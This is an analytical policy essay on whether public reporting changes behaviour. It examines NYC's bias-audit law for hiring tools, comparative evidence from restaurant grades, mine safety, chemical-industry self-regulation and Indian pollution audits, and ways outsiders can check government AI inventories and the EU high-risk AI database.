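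Even the published audits were of little use to applicants. Employers put them in page footers, career FAQs and lists of other legal notices, and the students often gave up searching after clicking through well over a dozen pages. None of the audits explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues rightly avoid concluding that 95% of the employers were breaking the law, since many may not have used a covered tool. Others may not have known about the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, and some may have chosen not to publish an audit they had done.

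The biggest difficulty is that employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence, including a person's judgment. If two employers buy the same resume scorer, one that gives the score twice the weight of the interview must publish an audit, while one that weights them equally need not. An applicant can't see the weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

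Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but an employer that wanted to avoid an audit would have given the same answer. Similarly, a US agency can avoid questions about safeguards by deciding that its AI isn't high-impact.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the lack of an audit can't be read as either obedience or violation. The students found 14 audits among the 267 employers with jobs in the city. If only 14 of those employers used a covered tool, all of them had posted their audits, but if 140 did, nine in ten had failed to.

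A published audit doesn't prove that an employer uses a covered tool, either. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Cautious companies may publish audits they aren't required to, so even the 18 isn't a reliable count of employers using covered tools.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, a suspiciously good result. Auditors told the same research group in interviews that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold, though the tools in the published audits may have been mostly fair. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer didn't reply when the researchers asked about it, and it may simply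 have stopped using the tool in the city.

Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would give an applicant's lawyer a strong starting point. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are hiding bad results for this reason, but their evidence fits that explanation well.

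The study did find one sign of changed behavior. An employer said it used automated hiring tools widely but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. This is one company's unverified account, and it is unclear whether the decision helped applicants. If the tools were biased, it protected applicants in the city but not elsewhere. It may have hurt the city's applicants if the tools were fairer than the recruiters who replaced them.

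### The Comptroller checks the city's work

New York City gave this job to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which has investigators and so could do it much better than students with web browsers. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 was ineffective.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about automated hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). Applicants who never receive a notice may not know that a tool was used, so they have no reason to complain. Those who did know may not have been able to reach DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk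 for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was advised to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff rechecked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the independence of the auditors, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Fewer than 17 companies may be involved, since one company can commit several violations, and none of the violations has been proved.

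Still, the difference between 17 and one reflects poorly on DCWP. Its reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. The law's disclosure requirement had some value, because the published audits contained enough information for a more careful reader to find problems, but the city had not made good use of them.

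The recheck shows much less about employers in general, because DCWP had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits. An employer that posted a flawed audit was therefore more likely to be examined than one that posted nothing, which gave employers a reason not to post.

Wright and colleagues believed that DCWP had no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempted it. The Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using covered tools, and DCWP could have done the same.

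DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. This is a weak defense, because the department had barely looked at the employers that published nothing. Its lack of resources was a better excuse. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, had told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

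DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and closer reviews of bias audits, which would help it judge the audits that employers publish. But it declined to research why there were so few complaints, create a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. These steps would have helped it find employers that publish nothing.

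### A tougher regulator

DCWP has since become tougher, at least on business in general. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026, and the city has increased the department's budget and staff. The department has sued a delivery company over wages and won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency. But Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), which describes the department's main actions through early April, includes no case under Local Law 144.

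By the autumn, Levine was emphasizing enforcing existing laws as part of the city's AI strategy, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated employment tools before DCWP contacts them. DCWP now has a research and analytics division, which could help it investigate employers that have published nothing. The threat of enforcement may already be prompting some companies to find out which tools they use, although WilmerHale, a law firm that sells compliance advice, has an interest in stressing the danger.

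A New York City Council bill proposed in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement, Hoodline reported. The council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Neither measure would necessarily let an applicant find out whether a particular employer had wrongly decided that the law didn't apply.

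Connecticut takes a different approach, described in Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). From October 2027, employers there must give applicants and employees written notice of an automated tool, including its trade name and the sources of its data, but they don't have to commission a bias audit. With the trade name, a journalist or lawyer can investigate the same product across many employers. Courts may also consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test their tools, though not to publish bad results.

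But Connecticut's duty applies only if the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision. Employers will probably have to judge that themselves at first, and some will decide close cases in their own favor.

### Layoffs and the reasons for them

New York State asks employers about AI when they report planned mass layoffs. Since 2025, the notice they must file has included a question on whether automation was a cause. No employer answered yes in the question's first months.

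Employers elsewhere have been much more willing to blame AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the United States (21% of the total) in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, and were tying it to long-term plans (Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

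The two sets of answers aren't directly comparable, since one covers only New York's early notices and the other covers the whole country over a longer period. Still, the contrast with New York's zeros is striking, and it has several plausible explanations.

Automation may have caused few of the early layoffs in New York. Or employers may have thought "no" was safer, since a "yes" could anger workers and draw attention from politicians. A "no" could also be honest in many cases, because companies often cut jobs for several reasons at once. If sales fall and a manager also expects AI to do some of the work, the manager can truthfully say that sales were the cause.

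The public announcements could be misleading instead. Telling investors that the company is using AI to become more efficient sounds much better than admitting it hired too many people. Challenger's total depends on the reasons employers give, so it measures how often they blame AI, not how many jobs AI has replaced. An increase from 54,694 to 142,393 could reflect more automation, more willingness to mention it, or both.

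Comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells the state would be more informative. If it told investors that AI had allowed it to cut 300 jobs in New York, but told the state that automation wasn't a cause of the same layoff, officials could ask it to explain the contradiction. They could make this comparison without entering the company's offices or understanding its software, but it wouldn't expose a company that gave the same false account to both.

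Other governments are adopting similar requirements. In September 2026, California passed a law that requires employers to disclose more when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The law did not change the penalties in the state's existing layoff-notice law, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The employer still decides whether AI "caused" the layoff, so it has considerable room to choose the answer that suits it.

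In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Annual reports could reveal changes that layoff notices miss, such as a company not replacing clerks who leave. The state could compare the reported hiring changes with payroll records, but those records can't show whether AI caused the changes.

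## What has public reporting changed in fields where its effects were measured?

It is hard to tell whether reporting caused a change in what an agency does, because an agency that repairs a tool after listing it in a report might have repaired it anyway. To find out, a researcher needs a comparison group of similar organizations that did not have to report and a measure of the result that doesn't come from the reports, and no study of AI reporting has had both.

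Some other fields have had public reporting long enough for researchers to measure its effects, and the results are mixed. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, mention one study in which nursing home ratings had only a "minimal" effect on where patients went. In another study they mention, publishing heart surgery results did more harm than good because hospitals became choosier about their patients.

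### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display in their windows a grade card based on their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results at the door.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Jin and Leslie reported three effects of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

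The hospital figure mattered most because inspectors might have raised the scores by grading more leniently. Jin and Leslie used admissions to show that the kitchens had actually become cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

Ho and colleagues had also believed the result. They reexamined it because they were planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and couldn't understand why hospital admissions there varied too much to detect a similar effect. The original Los Angeles data covered only 1995 to 1999. When they extended it, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state just before the county introduced restaurant grade cards. The main cause seems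 to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Illness was already falling by 1998, and it fell just as far in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles cards begin) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
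| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had, but the model showed about the same "effect" there. The model also wrongly assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison group, the original model estimated a fall in admissions of about 24%. The corrected model estimated a rise of about 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

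Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply published under the same title, still found a pronounced fall compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in neighboring counties.

It is hard to believe that restaurant grading in Los Angeles immediately reduced foodborne illness across Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, point out that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles. The supposed effect also appeared throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998, before Los Angeles inspectors could have graded most of the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants. Contaminated eggs are a much simpler explanation.

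The grades may still have prevented some illness. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, so a modest benefit could easily be hidden by random variation. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the program began to 83% by 2003. But without the hospital result, nobody can rule out the possibility that inspectors became more lenient rather than kitchens becoming cleaner. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, gives some reason to worry because it found that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that the city's grades were unreliable.

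Ho and colleagues did not dispute the revenue finding, and other evidence suggests that diners respond to grades. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review website Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent poor-hygiene alert reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to get a second one. The city had already scored these restaurants, so the change came from showing people the scores while they were choosing where to eat.

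Los Angeles also offers some support for voluntary reporting. Some cities in the county adopted the ordinance months late, and until then restaurants there could decide whether to display their cards. Jin and Leslie found only small differences in hygiene scores between voluntary and mandatory display, though they warned that restaurants may have expected display to become mandatory soon. The restaurants also had much less freedom than a company writing a responsible-AI report, because they could hide a bad grade but couldn't choose what the inspector measured or set their own grades.

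### Mine safety in financial reports

US mine operators must report safety information to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which publishes it on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records in those reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists what the reports must include, such as violations, citations, legal actions and deaths. These owners must also file a separate notice when they receive certain serious orders from MSHA.

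Mine safety records were public with or without the Dodd-Frank Act, so the law changed only where people would see them, which makes it an unusually good test of disclosure. Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. After the law, mines with SEC-registered owners had about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries relative to the other mines, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 SEC-registered owners and counted citations per hour of inspection, so the drop in citations doesn't merely reflect fewer inspections.

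Investors' reactions seem to explain the change. When a company reported an "imminent danger" order to the SEC, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. The typical share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse. The same facts were available before, but many investors probably never looked at MSHA's website or struggled to make sense of it.

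The law came just after a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010, and disasters can improve safety even without new disclosure rules. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates fell by between 18% and 80% at mines in the same state in the second year after a disaster. MSHA also responded to Upper Big Branch with an "aggressive impact inspection program", according to testimony at a U.S. Senate hearing. The disaster and the inspections could explain why mines in general became safer, but not why those with SEC-registered owners improved more, unless inspectors or managers paid those mines special attention, which is possible because listed companies tend to be more visible.

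Citations, which come from government inspectors, fell by about as much as injuries, which suggests that operators did not lower their injury figures simply by reporting fewer injuries. Productivity at the affected mines also fell by 0.9%. Safer work is often slower, so this drop suggests that the companies changed more than their paperwork.

The mine study is therefore better evidence than the Los Angeles study that publicity can change behavior. It does not show that publicity works on its own, because government inspectors could already cite the mines and a regulator already collected their records.

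### A promise without penalties

AI developers' voluntary commitments have a closer parallel in the chemical industry. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the 1980s and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a program all its members had to adopt.

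The program had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for reducing pollution. Each year they assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, signed by the chief executive. No outside party had to check the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

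That year King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members had become cleaner than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the emissions US plants have had to report since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies over ten years. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size that made similar products.

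When the program began, members polluted more than comparable non-members. One analysis found that members then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which allowed for fixed differences between companies, found no statistically significant difference in their rates of improvement.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a typical member of Responsible Care could have truthfully reported large reductions. A reader would naturally have credited the program, and could have discovered the mistake only by looking at companies outside it.

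The study has weaknesses, several of which King and Lenox acknowledge. Their stricter analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others did, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The program also covered areas that emissions data can't measure, such as emergency planning. And non-members began improving faster after 1990, perhaps because the program drew critics' attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the program achieved.

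Still, these objections don't show that Responsible Care worked, and the industry later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry says it has replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

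### Reported pollution and measured pollution

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. But plants supply those figures themselves. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the figures with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's air monitors. They found that the large drops in air emissions plants reported did not always match the drops the monitors recorded.

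A mismatch at one monitor proves little about one plant, because wind, traffic and other factories also affect the air. Marchi and Hamilton therefore checked the numbers themselves against a pattern called Benford's law. In many kinds of data, more numbers begin with 1 than with 2, more with 2 than with 3, and so on. If the monitor readings follow this pattern but the plants' figures don't, somebody may have guessed or invented the plants' figures.

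These doubts would undermine King and Lenox's comparison only if members and non-members misreported differently. They are a much bigger problem for anyone who judges the inventory a success by adding up the reductions that plants reported. The problem persisted, and in 2019 the EPA's inspector general warned that some of the inventory's public data were inaccurate, according to INFOdocket's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

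### Changing who pays the auditor

Outside audits can fail badly if the auditors depend on the companies they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private firms that audited their pollution, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this system. For one group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements to check them. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

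Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was typically higher. The independent audits therefore showed nearly every plant complying. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported more truthfully and wrongly reported far fewer plants as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution.

The last result is the most important, and the experiment gives it stronger support than the other studies' results have. Plants were randomly assigned to the new system, so an outbreak, a disaster or a difference in the kind of company that joined is unlikely to explain the results.

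Duflo and colleagues changed several things about the audits at once, so their experiment can't show, for example, whether random assignment would be enough without spot checks. It also didn't test the effect of publicity. The audits mattered because an environmental regulator could act on them. Without one, plants might have ignored an honest report. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted their findings to Indian agencies and the US EPA.

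New York City's hiring law looks much more like Gujarat's old system than its new one, because employers hire and pay their own bias auditors.

### When reporting worked

In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that disclosure works when people can act on the information. It has to be simple and reach them while they are making a decision, and the organization has to care what they decide. Their main example was restaurant grading in Los Angeles, and Ho and colleagues criticize them for relying exclusively on the Los Angeles evidence. The best-known evidence that disclosure improves health therefore no longer supports the theory, but diners' behavior still fits it.

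The mine-safety case fits better because investors were already reading financial reports to decide which shares to hold, so they saw the safety records while making that decision. Managers had good reason to care if investors sold. The miners, who had the most to gain from safer mines, did not need to read the records.

In Responsible Care, companies sent their self-assessments to a trade association whose board consisted of chemical executives. Outsiders could see that a company was a member but not how well it performed. King and Lenox warn that such a program can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless companies look alike. They contrast the association with a similar body in the US nuclear power industry, which twice passed its own assessments to the federal regulator. In one case, the regulator inspected the plant concerned and ordered it to shut down.

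However, attentive readers can do little with a false report. Gujarat's regulator already had the power to punish polluters, but auditors were falsely telling it that the plants complied. The reports became useful only when the auditors stopped depending on the plants for work. Los Angeles had independent inspectors and interested diners, yet it's still unclear whether higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. A good measure is one that an organization can't easily improve without improving what it is meant to measure.

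Reporting seems most likely to change behavior when someone independent produces or checks the facts, and they reach a reader who can penalize the organization for bad ones. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways. The mine-safety law brought the facts to new readers, but government inspectors were already producing many of them. The Gujarat experiment made the auditors more independent, but a regulator with the power to punish was already reading their reports. Neither study shows what happens when only one of the two conditions is met, so a government that met only one might get some of the benefit, or none.

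### How AI use differs

Researchers can count injuries at mines and pounds of emissions from chemical plants, but they have no common unit for the harm that AI does. They can't add together a wrong Hurricane Score, a mistranslated immigration interview and a missed tumor, so they couldn't report that an agency's AI had become 11% safer.

This difference is partly due to effort, since pollution had no ready-made unit either. King and Lenox had to weight 246 chemicals, from chlorine gas to food coloring, and their weights were only moderately correlated (0.43) with an alternative set that the EPA was developing. Narrower groups of AI tools could have their own units, such as the share of honest claimants that a fraud model flags. New York City already has one for hiring tools, the impact ratio, though few employers publish theirs.

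AI systems also change faster than most things that governments inspect. A mine is still recognizable a year later, so a researcher can count its injuries before and after a new rule. But a developer can retrain a model and keep its name, and an agency can rename a tool that hasn't changed. Researchers can't measure whether a system improved if they can't identify it in both years, and many entries in the 2024 US inventory have no known match in 2025.

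Finally, few people can switch agencies the way a diner who sees a C in a restaurant window can eat next door. Even if an inventory entry is clear and honest, someone under ICE supervision can't get a score from a different immigration service, and a British benefit claimant can't take a claim anywhere but DWP.

The mine study suggests that this matters less than it seems to, since investors put pressure on the owners and miners became safer without changing jobs. Companies that use AI also have investors, but they may reward a company for exaggerating its AI use and never ask whether the AI harms anyone. For a government agency, the nearest equivalent is a legislature or a budget office, which can cut a tool's funding. But legislators usually lose nothing by ignoring a bad inventory entry, unlike a mutual fund, which may lose its own money if it ignores a dangerous mine.

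## Which reporting designs let outsiders detect problems?

Outsiders might want to detect any of four problems: a system missing from the inventory, a system in the wrong risk category, a reported safeguard that doesn't exist, or a system that harms people. A reporting design that exposes one of these can be useless for detecting the others. The Hurricane Score, for example, appeared in the public inventory in the highest risk category, with an answer to every safeguard question, but readers still couldn't tell whether it scored people wrongly.

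### Missing systems

To find AI systems missing from a list, outsiders need a second list, such as the one Dutch auditors made by asking government organizations about their AI. Comparing two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many systems are on neither.

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching another batch. If a quarter of the new batch have marks, they probably marked about a quarter of the fish in the lake. The same method can estimate the number of AI systems from two lists, using the formula N = (n1 × n2) / m, where N is the total number of systems, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of systems on both.

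Das and Guha compared several national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch (PSTW), a separate European collection of government technology projects. They published the overlaps but didn't use them to estimate totals. Norway's register had 179 records, PSTW had 65 for Norway, and 48 were on both lists. These counts give an estimated total of 179 × 65 / 48, or about 242 systems. The Norwegian register covers about 74% of that total. The two lists together contain 196 different systems, so about 46 would be on neither.

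The same calculation for three other countries gives much stranger results.

| Country | National register | PSTW | On both | Estimated total | Estimated coverage of national register |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 242 | 74% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 565 | 21% |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,993 | 4% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 28,131 | 5% |

The estimate of 28,000 AI systems in the Dutch government isn't credible, because the formula works only if both lists cover the same kinds of system, and these don't. The Dutch register includes simple algorithms, while Das and Guha kept only the PSTW records with AI as the main technology. The simple algorithms make the register longer without adding any possible matches, which inflates the estimate. The lists also differ in project stage. About 91% of the Dutch register's records describe systems in operation,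 while 41% of PSTW's records across all countries are pilots.

The formula also assumes that researchers have found every match. Das and Guha reviewed 490 possible pairs by hand and accepted only 81 across all their comparisons, but they warn that differences in language, naming and update timing may have hidden real matches. Missing nine matches in the Netherlands would have doubled the estimate from 14,000 to 28,000, while missing nine in Norway would have raised it only from 204 to 242. Estimates based on only a few matches are therefore too unreliable to be of much use.

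The Norwegian estimate of 74% is more believable, but it averages two different rates. Das and Guha's percentages imply that the Norwegian register had 33 of PSTW's 39 pilots but only 15 of its 26 other projects. Although these numbers are small, they suggest that the register could be much less complete for some kinds of system than for others.

A more serious problem is that some systems are unlikely to be on either list. An agency that keeps a fraud model out of its national register won't volunteer it to a European catalog. The formula treats the lists as independent, so it underestimates the number of systems that agencies want to hide. If PSTW took some of its entries from Norway's register, the resulting overlap would also make the register look more complete than it is.

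A better second list would come from records that officials keep for another purpose, such as contracts, security approvals or privacy notices. Contract records revealed the Small Business Administration's fraud-detection pilot, for example, though they miss tools that agencies build themselves. Matching the two lists would be much easier if every inventory entry included a contract number, as the US form required for vendor-built systems in 2024.

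### Wrong categories

A wrong category does more damage than most wrong answers because it can excuse an agency from the questions about safeguards. The obvious remedy is to require a written reason for every downgrade, including those that US agencies can now make without one.

Das and colleagues recommend that an entry give the old and new categories whenever a use moves into or out of the top category. The entry would also identify the office responsible and the evidence it considered, and state whether the system, the rules or only the record had changed. That last detail would be especially useful because readers could tell whether a tool had become safer or had only been relabelled.

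More fields can bring more boilerplate, as when the Justice Department used a single sentence for 32 systems. But agencies have also given reasons that, true or false, someone could check. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) justified its category for a face-matching tool at airline check-in by describing the tool as "an option for travelers, not a requirement." Any traveler can test that by trying to opt out. DHS wrote that the results of another tool "can only be utilized for investigative leads", which a defense lawyer could compare with the evidence behind a client's arrest. To limit boilerplate, OMB could send back any reason that would be equally true of dozens of other systems.

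Asking for reasons only when a category changes would also limit the work for agencies. Among the uses that Das and colleagues could link between 2024 and 2025, agencies moved 44 out of the top category. If a good explanation takes an hour, explaining these downgrades would take 44 hours in total, whereas answering a new question of the same length for all 3,611 entries would take one person nearly two years of full-time work.

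However, a rule about changes does nothing about a system that an agency misclassified from the start. The European Union partly addresses this problem by requiring some developers to register systems they consider low-risk.

### The European database

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk in areas such as education, hiring and law enforcement. A provider, usually the company that develops the system, can decide that its system in one of these areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still register it. The European Commission's current text of *Article 49* keeps this duty after the Act's 2026 amendments.

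However, the amendments reduced what the provider has to disclose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deletes two items from the form: the summary of why the provider's legal condition applies and the list of countries where the system is available. The provider still has to give the legal condition it relies on, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*.

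Removing the summary was a poor way to save money. The summary only had to be short, and it was the part of the entry that an outsider could have disputed. Providers must still document their reasoning, and national authorities can request it, but a journalist or a rejected job applicant has no such right. Some providers would have written boilerplate, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. The shorter entry is still better than nothing, because a researcher could use it to list the hiring tools whose makers had exempted themselves and investigate the least plausible exemptions.

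The entries for high-risk systems should be much more informative. Providers must describe the data a system uses and how it works, and attach the system's instructions and a declaration that it complies with the law. If an independent body has certified the system, the provider must also attach the certificate. Public authorities that use the system must link to the provider's entry and summarize their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and, where applicable, data protection.

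These links could be the database's best feature. The European Commission's *Article 71* says the public information should be machine-readable, so a researcher who found a flaw in one product could quickly list the public authorities using it. But private companies that merely use a high-risk system don't have to register, so job applicants can't use the database to find out which employers use a particular hiring tool.

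The database's non-public section covers policing, migration and border control. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can open it, yet its entries contain less information than the public ones. They leave out how a system works, any certificate, and the summaries of the system's effects on rights. If the provider has declared the system not high-risk, the entry also leaves out the condition the provider relied on.

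Withholding details from the public is defensible because criminals could use them to avoid detection. This is a much weaker reason to withhold them from regulators, although leaks are possible. Regulators may be able to get the missing documents in other ways, but they would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

None of this works yet because the database has not opened. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission did not expect to open it until the second half of 2027. The amendments postponed the high-risk rules for these areas to December 2, 2027, but not the separate article on registration. Henning pointed out that companies might therefore have had to register by August 2, 2026, in a database that did not exist.

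Older systems could be missing for much longer. Under the amended Act, the rules generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they take effect. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. An old hiring tool used only by private employers might never have to appear.

Still, the Act requires member states to set penalties for breaking its rules, which is more than the US inventory has.

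### Safeguards that don't exist

A "yes" to a safeguard question is easy to give and hard for outsiders to disprove. Das and colleagues found that the Interior Department answered mostly yes to a question about security authorization in 2024 and mostly no in 2025, with 52 linked uses changing from yes to no. The department may have lost track of 52 authorizations, adopted a new process, or interpreted the question differently. An authorization can also cover a larger system that contains the AI, so even a truthful yes doesn't show that anyone examined the AI itself.

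Written answers can be just as empty. In many entries, the Justice Department answered questions about risk by saying that the person responsible had "relied on DOJ AI governance practices". As of April 2026, only 18.1% of entries for deployed high-impact uses listed operator training as in place, and even those didn't describe what operators learned about overriding the AI.

Agencies should attach evidence to their reports. For a test, that means the date, the version of the system, who ran the test, how many cases they used, and how often the system was wrong for different groups of people. State auditors found problems that New York City had missed in employers' published bias audits. They couldn't have done so if employers had only ticked a box to say that an audit existed.

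But test results attached to a report can also mislead. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported false results until the plants they audited stopped choosing and paying them, so readers need to know who paid the tester. The European database will have a similar weakness, because a declaration of conformity is the provider's own statement and the form doesn't require the underlying test results.

The risk of helping people evade detection is more serious here than with a simple list. If a benefits agency publishes the exact signs of fraud its model looks for, fraudsters will avoid them. Publishing how much fraud the model misses might also embolden some fraudsters. But fraudsters gain almost nothing from learning how often the model flags honest claimants, which is the figure those claimants most need. An agency could publish that figure and show the sensitive details only to an auditor.

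Another objection is that record-keeping can displace the oversight it is supposed to document. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi and colleagues examine how keeping records for accountability reshapes oversight. The concern is plausible when the same few people have to both monitor a system and report on it. Das and Guha note that somebody has to find the systems, interpret the rules, coordinate between offices, and check and update the submissions, and outsiders rarely see this work.

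This is a good argument against asking agencies to write new prose about their safeguards. It is much weaker against asking them to attach a test report, because an agency that tested its AI should already have one. If an agency has to create the report from scratch, it was probably missing a safeguard, and the reporting rule helped reveal that.

### How many entries to check

Even with documents attached, no one has time to check thousands of entries properly, but checking a random sample can work well. If a share p of the entries are wrong, the chance that n random entries are all correct is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one wrong entry is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

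If 5% of the entries are wrong and an auditor checks 60, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The chance is nearly the same whether the list has 600 entries or 6,000. With only ten checks, it falls to 40%. If only 1% of entries are wrong, the auditor would have to check about 300 for the same 95% chance.

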